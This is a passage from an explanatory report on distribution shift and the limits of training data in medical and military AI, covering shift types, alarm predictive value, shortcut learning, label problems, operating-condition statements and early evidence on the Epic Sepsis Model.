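# Distribution shift and the limits of training data in healthcare and national security AI

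## What distribution shift is and why it causes errors

Distribution shift, also called dataset shift or drift, is a statistical difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can affect any model trained on past data, from one that estimates a patient's risk of dying to one that searches satellite images for vehicles. It matters in hospitals and armed forces because a wrong output can injure someone, and because the software keeps producing scores in the usual format, with no error message, when the data shift.

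Two invented examples show the problem. A hospital installs a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on wards where one patient in ten has the condition, then extends it to wards where one in fifty does. The share of alarms that are correct falls from nearly half on the original wards to one in seven on the new ones. In the second example, an army uses a classifier trained on summer images of open desert to look for missile launchers in snowy forest. The classifier labels logging trucks as launchers, with confidence scores close to 100%.

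Both programs are the same as when they passed their tests, but the cases have changed. That change is enough to cause errors because of how developers build and test such models.

### What a test score measures

Call the inputs X (a patient's temperature, age and blood results, or the pixels of an image) and the outcome Y (sepsis or no sepsis, launcher or no launcher). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of each combination of inputs and outcome in some population. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, describe training as a search for the function f with the lowest expected error over that distribution:

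R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x,y) dx dy

L is the loss, here 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so R(f) is the probability of a mistake. Nobody knows p(x,y), so developers choose the f with the lowest average error on a sample from it, say 50,000 past admissions.

Before training, the developers set aside some of the admissions. The error rate on these held-out cases is a fair estimate of R(f), since the model was not trained on them. But they come from the same wards, years and record system as the training data, so p(x,y) in the formula is still the distribution of the training data. If the patients the model is later used on follow a different distribution, their error rate is a different integral, and the held-out error rate does not estimate it, no matter how many cases were held out.

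Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients under 80 and 50% of older patients. At a hospital where the older group makes up 2% of admissions, its held-out error is 5.9%. At another hospital, where the older group makes up 40%, its error is 23%, even though its error rate within each age group is the same. The model performed just as poorly on older patients at the first hospital, but there were too few of them to raise the average much.

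Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues point out in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods assume the data distribution is the same in training and in use. Dataset shift is the failure of that assumption. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as any case in which the joint distribution differs between training and use.

### Three ways the distribution can change

That definition covers too much to be of practical help, so researchers divide it according to which part of P(X,Y) has moved. The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

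P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for someone with given inputs. P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among people with a given outcome, such as the spread of temperatures among septic patients.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients that a hospital then uses on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic in both groups. The nearest published example for defence comes from remote sensing. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a classifier trained on images of one region in one season, then used on different terrain or in different weather. An army that moves its image search from desert to forest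 faces the same kind of shift.

*Prevalence shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Machine-learning researchers also call this prior probability shift or label shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the yearly rise and fall of influenza as an example. A hypothetical naval example is a model that screens ships for smuggled weapons. When an embargo begins, the share of ships that are smuggling rises, but smugglers' ships and routes look much as they did before.

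*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and outcome, so that the same input now means something different. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives the example of blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Older tests came back positive almost only in patients with a heart attack, but newer high-sensitivity tests come back positive in a variety of conditions. A model that learned from the old records that detectable troponin means a heart attack has learned a rule that no longer holds. In network defence, either the organisation or its attackers can cause the change. Suppose that a burst of logins at three in the morning used to indicate an intruder. That relation weakens if the organisation hires staff in another timezone who log in at that hour, or if intruders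 notice that these logins get them caught and start logging in at noon.

Adversaries such as intruders study a classifier and change their behaviour to defeat it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues conclude that this can introduce any kind of shift. Hospitals rarely face this problem because, although their patients may change, they do not do so to mislead the classifier.

Prevalence shift, like concept shift, changes P(Y|X). Bayes' rule gives P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), so when sepsis becomes rarer, a patient with a given fever is less likely to have it. The formal definition in Moreno-Torres and colleagues allows for this because it holds P(X|Y) fixed, but their closing summary lists P(Y|X) as the fixed part, which is not true in general. Under prevalence shift, the whole change in P(Y|X) follows from the new base rate and multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, whereas concept shift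 can change the odds differently for different patients.

### Causes, mixtures and disputed cases

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, sorts shifts by their source: changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour, such as doctors recording different diagnoses after payment rules change. This list is more useful to clinicians than the statistical one because they can see a new scanner or a new kind of patient, but can't directly observe a factor of P(X,Y). The statistical list is still needed because a single cause can change any of the factors.

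Distribution shift can begin before the model is built, with the selection of training data. Developers rarely have data on everyone, and the effect depends on who is missing. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish four cases. If records are missing purely at random, the only harm is a smaller sample. If inclusion depends on the inputs, as when a hospital exports only the records of patients under 80, the result can be covariate shift. If it depends on the outcome, as when a research team collects equal numbers of sick and healthy patients to have enough sick ones, the result can be prevalence shift, which in this example is deliberate. If it depends on both, any of the three types of shift can result.

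Real events often change several factors at once. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, because of spurious alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, attribute the alarms to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is a change in P(X). They add that the shift fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a change in P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues had called such combined shifts rarer than shifts of a single kind and, at the time, impossible to solve. They give no count to show that combined shifts are rarer, and hospital examples since then give little reason to rely on that claim.

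Changes in record-keeping are especially hard to classify. When American insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately jumped by more than 20%, according to an analysis of claims from over 18 million adults that Finlayson and colleagues cite. This was concept shift, because the categories' boundaries had changed, not patients' health, but in the database it looks like prevalence shift. Similarly, when new sepsis codes and payment groups took effect, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight. Recorded mortality among those patients fell, as one would expect if hospitals had begun applying the label to less sick patients.

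The type of shift also depends on which inputs the model uses. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that was trained to predict death from COVID-19 using patients from before vaccines existed, and that would greatly overestimate the risk after vaccination. If vaccination status is not an input, patients who look the same to the model as earlier patients now face a lower risk, so P(Y|X) has changed. If it is an input, the same event is a covariate shift into a region with no training cases. The paper classifies the example as "data shift". In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), who report the consensus of an expert group at the British medicines regulator, classify a similar example as covariate drift. Their definition requires only that P(X) has changed,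 not that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, so their categories overlap, while those of Moreno-Torres and colleagues are mutually exclusive. Anyone reading about "drift" in a vendor's document needs to know which convention the vendor follows.

The labels are useful because the kind of shift determines what a deployer can detect. A deployer can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, before any outcomes are known. Prevalence shift usually changes the inputs too, because the proportions of sick and healthy cases among them have changed. Amos Storkey illustrates this with a spam filter in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. If most incoming messages are full of typical spam words, a spam rate near zero is hard to believe, even if no message has been labelled. Pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged, so the deployer cannot detect it from the inputs and has to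 wait for outcomes.

Rotalinti and colleagues warn against reading a decline in performance as proof of concept drift, because covariate and prevalence shift can also reduce performance. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume P(Y|X) has not changed, which in practice usually cannot be verified without a separate test. They treat whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse as separate statistical questions. A change in the inputs may not reduce performance if it affects a feature the model hardly uses.

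The fix also depends on the kind of shift. When prevalence shifts, a deployer who knows the new prevalence can correct the predicted risks by arithmetic. Under covariate shift, the old records still reflect the right relation between inputs and outcomes, but the developer needs more cases of the kind that used to be scarce. After concept shift, some of the old records reflect a relation that no longer holds, so adding more of them will not help, and the developer needs recent cases with known outcomes.

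### How a fall in prevalence halves the value of an alarm, and worse

A risk model produces a score, and the deployer sets an *alert threshold*, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Several measures describe the results, and distribution shift affects them in different ways.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that trigger an alarm, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that do not. Both depend on the alarm threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies; among patients with a predicted risk of 0.8, about 80%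 should have the condition. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, and is probably the measure that matters most to the nurse who has to respond to them.

With prevalence π, the definition of PPV works out as

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Consider the invented sepsis model again, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, on 1,000 patients at each prevalence.

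| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The number of false alarms has barely changed, because nearly all patients were already healthy and the system still flags 10% of them. The number of correct alarms has fallen by four fifths. Staff must now check about seven alarms to find one septic patient, up from two.

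Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns by construction, and so is the AUROC. Each of them looks at septic and healthy patients separately, or compares one of each, so the relative size of the two groups never enters. A vendor could report an unchanged AUROC in perfect honesty while the nurses stop responding. Overall accuracy is worse as a guide, since it has gone slightly up. (On the second group of wards a system that never raised an alarm would score 98%.)

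Calibration has failed along with PPV. A random patient's odds of sepsis have fallen from 1:9 to 1:49, and every individual's odds shrink by the same ratio. When a previously well-calibrated model reports a 50% risk, the patient's actual risk is now about 16%. Guan and colleagues note that a model may also underpredict risk if it comes from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate and is used in one where the rate is 20%. They cite a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the ranking of patients by risk stayed stable while calibration deteriorated.

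The table is based on the assumption that septic patients look alike on both sets of wards, but they may well not. Those on the second set might come to attention earlier, with milder signs, and sensitivity would then fall too. The calculation isolates the effect of prevalence, which would seldom change alone in a real hospital.

### Where covariate shift does its damage

In principle, covariate shift need not do harm. Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for a person with given habits. A model with the correct P(Y|X) therefore stays correct for everyone.

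A shift in the inputs causes errors when the model has P(Y|X) only approximately right. For example, a straight line fitted to points along a curve runs close to the curve where most of the points are and departs from it elsewhere. If the points move along the curve, a different line fits best. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that if the chosen family of models cannot express the true relation, then with enough data it is best to weight each training case by the ratio P_use(x)/P_train(x), so that the fit concentrates on the region where the model will be used. If the family does contain the true relation, ordinary unweighted fitting is best in the long run. For samples of moderate size, the best weighting lies somewhere between the two.

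Storkey concludes from this that the benefit of weighting is mainly computational, since a richer model would fit the curve everywhere and not need the weights. Modern classifiers may be flexible enough to meet Shimodaira's condition, but his result holds only in the long run, and a flexible model can follow the true relation only where it has cases. If a group of patients has a true risk of 25% and the training data hold 1,200 of them, the observed rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points; with 12 of them, it is 12.5 points. The training objective does little to correct this because it is an average over all cases, which a tiny group hardly affects. Covariate shift therefore does damage when it moves cases into regions with little training data, but not when it brings in more of the well-covered patients. Weighting cannot help in a region with no training data, because it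 has no cases to weight.

One might hope that the model would at least signal its ignorance by returning a score near 50%. Many models do no such thing, and the reason is visible in the simplest of them. Logistic regression converts a distance from the decision boundary into a probability by means of an S-shaped curve. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use such a curve in an illustration with one input x:

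P(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/0.2))

The training cases cluster around −2 and 2. At x = 1 the formula gives 99.3%. At x = 5, where there are practically no training cases, it gives more than 99.99999%. The probability depends on how far x lies from the boundary, not on how many training cases are nearby. If the true relation bends back beyond x = 3, the output will not show it. The invented classifier that mistakes logging trucks in a forest for launchers fails in the same way. Some combination of edges and shapes puts the trucks far on the "launcher" side of a boundary that the developers fitted to desert images.

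Other models are better at reflecting gaps in their training data. A Gaussian process, for example, attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction and widens it when nearby data are missing. Its predictions and margins are still only as good as its assumptions about how smoothly the output varies with the input.

A single case can fall outside the range of the training data even when the data as a whole has not shifted. Such a case, for example an extreme laboratory value or an unreadable scan, is called an *out-of-distribution input*. Guan and colleagues say that shift usually causes a gradual decline in performance, whereas one such input can cause abrupt failure, including predictions that are confident and wrong. They do not test this claim, though the logistic curve shows how such failures can happen.

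### Failures that resemble distribution shift

A model that disappoints in use may have nothing to do with shift, and the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair.

Overfitting is the most familiar alternative explanation for a model's errors. An overfitted model has learned accidental patterns in its training sample, such as the fact that three of the four patients admitted on a certain Tuesday died. It does badly on any new cases, even those from the same hospital and year, so developers can detect the problem before release by testing on held-out cases. If training error is 3% and held-out error is 15%, the model is overfitted. If those figures are 5% and 6% but the error in use is 23%, overfitting is an unlikely explanation, and a difference between development and use is the first thing to suspect. This reasoning assumes that the held-out cases were separate from the training data.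 If records from the same patient appear in both sets, an overfitted model can still score well on the held-out cases.

A model trained on the wrong outcome label may predict the recorded outcome well, but that isn't the outcome anyone wanted to know. For example, a developer who uses the sepsis billing code as Y gets a model of which patients the hospital bills for sepsis, and the model will score well when tested against the same code. P(X,Y) can stay stable for years, so comparing old data with new won't reveal the problem. The error is in the definition of the task, and finding it requires a comparison with a better measure of the illness. Label error and distribution shift overlap when payment rules change, because hospitals then assign the billing code differently.

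A stale record is a database entry that was once true but wasn't updated when the world changed. For example, a patient's file may list a drug that her doctor stopped last year, or a military database may list a building as a barracks after it has become a clinic. The model may have the relation between X and Y exactly right and still give a harmful answer because the X it received is false. Retraining doesn't fix this, and a statistical monitor that compares thousands of inputs with thousands of others won't detect one outdated entry. The remedy is to check the entry against the world before acting on it, an issue that the Minab strike in Iran raises. Guan and colleagues use "knowledge staleness" for a different problem, a form of concept shift in which the model itself embodies outdated diagnostic criteria, even though the patient's record can be entirely correct.

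## Judging what the training data can support

A deployer can predict many of a model's failures before running it by finding out what data it was trained on. The deployer should do this review before deciding to buy or field the system, and use it to write down the *operating conditions*, meaning the range of people, places, equipment and circumstances in which the system is meant to work. If the vendor cannot answer a question about one of these conditions, the deployer should record the gap and treat that condition as untested.

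### What to ask about the data

Judging training data starts with who or what is in it, including the cases without the condition. *AI-powered skin spectral imaging enables instant sepsis diagnosis and outcome prediction* describes a model, built in 2021, that recognised sepsis from images of the skin with an AUROC of 0.91. Its comparison group consisted of healthy volunteers and patients having pancreatic surgery, whereas an intensive-care doctor has to tell septic patients from other critically ill ones. On new data from intensive care, the model scored 0.73. The research team had doubted the first result and never submitted it to peer review. A buyer could have found the problem from one table describing the comparison group.

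The next things to check are the dates, places and equipment behind the data. Project Maven, an American military programme that began in 2017, used machine learning to find objects in drone video, and its labelled images came largely from operations in Africa and the Middle East. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a think-tank report from about 2023, cites a former official who said that the data suited clear skies and high sun over desert and that performance dropped in snow, though he gave no figures. Equipment can also change while the make and model stay the same. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* warns that sensor wear and software updates alter the signal, so a team that enrols its sick patients first and its healthy ones later may train a model to recognise the date.

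The deployer then asks how each label came about. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recommends asking who was tested, who was referred and which settings used confirmatory tests. Labels also depend on how a disease definition is applied to hospital records. *MGP-AttTCN*, a paper on sepsis prediction, compares two ways of doing this for sepsis. If a patient has severe liver failure and collapses some time later, one method dates the sepsis from the liver failure and the other from the collapse. The stricter method also leaves out many patients, probably the less sick ones, which makes the remaining cases easier to predict. A vendor may therefore have a higher AUROC than its rival only because it chose easier labels.

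The deployer should ask separately for the share of missing values by ward and by patient group, because developers often fill these values in. *Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 review of 107 risk models built on electronic health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data. Developers commonly enter a normal result for any test that nobody ordered. If a short-staffed ward skipped the test for a very sick patient, the record then shows a normal result.

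Someone should also inspect the data directly. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked through two widely used public collections of chest X-rays and found a blank grey image, incorrect patient ages and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. Three of the five images they inspected for chest drains showed a drain but were labelled as having none, though five images are too few to estimate an error rate. Inspection requires access to the data, which the contract may not give. One senior defence executive told CSIS that negotiating data rights and sharing agreements took up more of his time than anything else.

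### Shortcuts

Some limits of training data remain no matter how many more records of the same kind the developer collects. One is the *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable connection to that outcome.

In the classic medical example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used images from Indiana as an outside test. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from NIH alone, and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

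The pooled score was so much higher because the hospital alone strongly predicted whether an image was positive. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity (here, the share of positive images that came from Mount Sinai) and specificity (the share of negative images that came from the NIH). At the overall prevalences, these were about 92% and 80% in the test set, which average to 86%.

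A network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right for more than 99.9% of images from either. It could identify the hospital from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but also from most other regions, so cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. The gap in pneumonia prevalence came partly from labelling, because Mount Sinai reports were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

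Zech and colleagues isolated the effect by drawing 10,000 patients from each hospital and varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 on those from Indiana. With the same amount of data, the uneven split greatly improved the held-out score but apparently made the model worse for other hospitals. More images in the same proportions would only have strengthened the link between hospital and disease. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had just 39 positive images. In the study's main comparisons, performance fell significantly at outside hospitals in three cases out of five.

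Later work found a more extreme form of the same fault. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models and found that they lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. Swapping the left and right markers between images changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches did, which is direct evidence that the models used the markers.

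Careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 image sets for differences in sharpness and contrast that a model could use as shortcuts. It found them in the one set assembled by computer scientists and in none of the three curated by medical professionals. Those three sets may still contain other shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues paired positive images from one of them with negative images from another collection in the same Spanish region, and models trained on the combined dataset still performed much worse at outside hospitals.

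Some shortcuts are part of medical practice everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a model can score well by finding drains. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study that measured an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. When they tested MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812. This gap is much smaller, and their other evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains is suggestive at best because the drain labels were faulty. But Zech and colleagues point out that a drain detector could pass tests at many hospitals and still be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no drain yet.

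A deployer can check for shortcuts a model could learn by tabulating the outcome by hospital, scanner, ward or flight. If the rates differ widely and a model could identify the source from the inputs, the vendor needs to show that its model does not depend on the source.

### Selective recording

A hospital knows the result of a test only for patients who had the test. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes the common practice of labelling untested patients negative. In many sepsis models, these patients are negative by definition because the label is derived from laboratory results.

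Suppose that 10% of patients in each of two groups have sepsis, and that doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. Suppose also that the test is always accurate and that sick patients are no more likely to be tested than healthy ones. The records will show sepsis in 8% of the first group and 4% of the second, so a model trained on them will estimate that the second group has half the risk. Training on a hundred times as many records would make this wrong estimate more precise, and evaluating the model on held-out records would not reveal the error, because their labels have the same gap. In reality, doctors test the patients they worry about, which would make the error smaller if those patients were the ones more likely to have sepsis.

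Training only on tested patients avoids false negatives but produces a model for people whom a doctor already suspected of having the condition. Developers cannot always correct for this selection. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the case in which the decision to test depends partly on information the model never receives, such as how ill the patient looked. Treatment can also hide outcomes. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgement to label such cases, but describes these labels as informed guesses.

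Military image archives probably have the same defect. Drones fly where commanders expect to find something, and analysts label what they notice. If everyone misses a launcher, the training data records it as empty ground. The remedy in both fields is to collect outcomes for a random sample, by testing some patients whom nobody suspected or by having analysts search randomly chosen images more carefully than usual. A few hundred such cases can reveal an error that would not show up in a million ordinary records.

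### Labels that stand in for the thing of interest

Even a complete set of labels may record the wrong outcome, as with the sepsis billing codes above. American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, and one widely used score predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that the score ranked Black patients as less needy than equally sick white patients, because they had less access to care and so cost less. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* quotes the study's figures, which indicate that correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

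Data from more patients would have improved the score's predictions of cost without correcting the error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* therefore includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The same check applies to the labels of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is discussed with the hospital evidence. In defence, the label "hostile vehicle" might record only that a commander once decided to strike the vehicle.

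### Rare events, new events and the coverage of combinations

More data of the same kind helps only slowly with rare events, and it cannot help with events that have never happened. One test set in the study by Pedersen and colleagues contains 21,770 chest X-rays, of which 82 show a collapsed lung. Only four of those 82 came from one of the two makes of scanner, which was too few to calculate a margin of error.

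Armed forces also need some data that exist only in wartime. A peacetime archive, for example, has no pictures of a vehicle that an opponent has kept hidden. CSIS notes that Russian officials have called the war in Ukraine their best opportunity yet to collect training data on NATO equipment.

A count of images hides such gaps because it doesn't show how many images cover each combination of conditions. Suppose an image detector has to work with five sensors, in four seasons, over six kinds of terrain and against four kinds of concealment. That makes 5 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 480 combinations. If a vendor offers 10,000 labelled images, each combination would have about 21 if the images were spread evenly.

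They rarely are. Say that one sensor took 2% of the images, winter accounts for 5%, forest for 5% and camouflage netting for 5%, and that these proportions are independent. Each condition looks respectable when listed alone, with 200 to 500 images. The expected number showing all four together is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025

so there is probably none. To expect 20 of them, the vendor would need eight million images collected in the same way, or one winter flight over a forest with the right sensor and some nets. Even the 20 might be less than they seem. Consecutive video frames of one truck are closer to one example than to 20.

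Nobody knows whether a model will fail on an empty combination, since it may carry over what it learned about nets in summer. A less demanding standard is to cover every pair of conditions, such as each sensor with each terrain. There are 134 pairs here and each image covers six, so a few dozen well-chosen images could include every pair at least once. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, took this idea from software testing and used it to choose training and test sets. They demonstrated it on images of handwritten digits, which are far simpler than drone imagery, so the method is better supported as a way to find gaps in the data than as proof that a model will work. Viewing angle also belongs on the list of conditions, as an Air Force targeting experiment among the defence cases shows.

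### What synthetic data can add

Synthetic data, which a simulation or a generative model produces, can fill a gap when the developer understands what is missing. For example, if engineers know a launcher's shape and how the sensor forms an image, they can render the launcher from new angles and in new lighting.

Synthetic edits can also reveal shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a tool that adds a disease finding to a real chest X-ray, so the edited image can be compared with the original. If adding one disease raises a model's score for an unrelated one, the model has probably learned that the two occur together. The results suggest that leading models trained to detect many diseases at once use such shortcuts.

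Simulation cannot supply facts that its makers lack, such as how common sepsis is on a particular ward, whether an untested patient was ill, or how an opponent will hide its vehicles next year. CSIS contrasts war with the board game Go, where the simulator is identical to the real game and a program can learn by playing against itself. In a simulated war, a program is as likely to learn the simulator's flaws as useful tactics. The report also called synthetic data promising but mostly immature, a judgement now about three years old.

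Synthetic examples can create a shortcut. If every picture of a rare launcher is a rendering and every other picture is a photograph, the model can learn to detect renderings, just as the COVID-19 models learned to detect the source of the X-ray. The deployer should ask for separate counts of real and synthetic cases in each condition, and should accept a performance claim only if it is based on real cases.

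### What changes with general-purpose models

Many products now build on a large language or vision model trained on very broad data, which removes some gaps in coverage. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared older neural networks with twelve large models for microscope slides of tissue. The large models performed better on altered images and unfamiliar data, although increasing their size brought diminishing gains.

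Shortcuts persist in pathology foundation models. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) took each slide image, found the 50 others that a model represented as most similar, and divided the number from the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only one of ten models had a ratio above 1 (1.2), meaning that its matches shared a cancer type more often than a medical centre. A simple classifier using another model's representations could identify the medical centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later evaluation of 20 models, in which none was fully robust, but models with more training data tended to be more robust. Larger collections may draw on more hospitals, in which case the variety of the data would explain the greater robustness,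 rather than the quantity.

The deployer usually cannot inspect the training data of a general-purpose model. A hospital, for example, cannot count the septic dialysis patients in it or check whether it includes a public test set. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) were able to exclude one model from an outside test because they knew it had been trained on the test collection. For a closed model, the deployer's own unpublished cases are safer evidence than a public test set.

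Training data also end at a *cutoff date*. A language model with a cutoff in January was not trained on a treatment guideline published in June, and may confidently give the old one. Developers can let the model look up current documents, as Guan and colleagues recommend, but its answers then depend on someone keeping those documents up to date.

The vendor may also replace the model without changing the product's name. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, took the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation may not come from an update, because language models can give different answers even on the same day, and a different answer is not always worse. Still, the variation is too large for a hospital to assume that a test from several months ago applies to the current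 product. Bouaziz and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate radiology reports and could not say afterwards which version they had used. A contract should therefore name the exact version and its cutoff date, require notice of any replacement, and keep the old version available long enough to test the new one.

### A specimen statement of operating conditions

According to the trade site Unmanned Systems Technology, the defence vendor Sightline Intelligence holds that a test set defines a "confidence envelope" outside which performance is unreliable. The statement of operating conditions describes that envelope in terms a nurse or an image analyst can use. Its exclusions are the most important part, and each should follow from a gap that the review found. The two examples below are invented. The sepsis alarm has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the earlier worked example, and the detector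 uses the 10,000 images discussed above.

| | Sepsis alarm | Image detector |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Prompts a nurse to assess a patient for sepsis. Does not rule sepsis out. | Marks possible missile launchers for an analyst to check. Does not identify targets for attack. |
| Works for | Adults on general wards at two named hospitals | Three named launcher types in open desert or scrub |
| Do not use for | Children, pregnant patients, intensive care | Snow, forest, towns, night, camouflage netting |
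| Equipment and inputs | Current record system; temperature, pulse and blood pressure from the past four hours | Two named cameras at 1,000–3,000 metres, in clear daylight |
| Training data | 50,000 admissions, 2022–2025 | 10,000 images from 140 flights, 2024–2025; no synthetic images |
| Labels | Two doctors reviewed each chart, plus 400 random patients who had no sepsis test | Two analysts labelled each image; ground reports confirmed 60% of launchers |
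| Known gaps | Only 31 septic patients on dialysis | Nine images with partial concealment; decoys never tested |
| Measured performance | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%; 47% of alarms correct where 10% of patients have sepsis, 14% where 2% do | Finds 88% of launchers, with one false mark per 40 images, within the conditions above |
| Version | 2.1; vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change | 4.0; no updates during a deployment without a new test |
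| Outside these conditions | Software hides the score; staff use the ordinary sepsis checklist | Software shows "not valid here"; analysts search the image themselves |
| Expires | After 12 months, or when the record system or sepsis test changes | After six months, or on a change of camera, region or season |

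## Evidence from hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals have run the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial sepsis alarm, so researchers can compare its performance across very different sites. Epic Systems released the first version in 2018 and a redesigned one in 2022. The results for both help separate distribution shift from other causes of poor performance.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

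Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression. It combines patient data using weights that are kept small during training to limit overfitting. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News). Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested it on 27,697 adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

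The AUROC was 0.63, which the researchers called substantially worse than Epic's own figure. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. That is about 6,900 stays, 843 of them with sepsis, so the positive predictive value was about 12%. Alerting on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 460 cases.

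Distribution shift could explain some of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's, but some of it could also be label error, because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, while Michigan used clinical criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Medicare. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis and that the two sides disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

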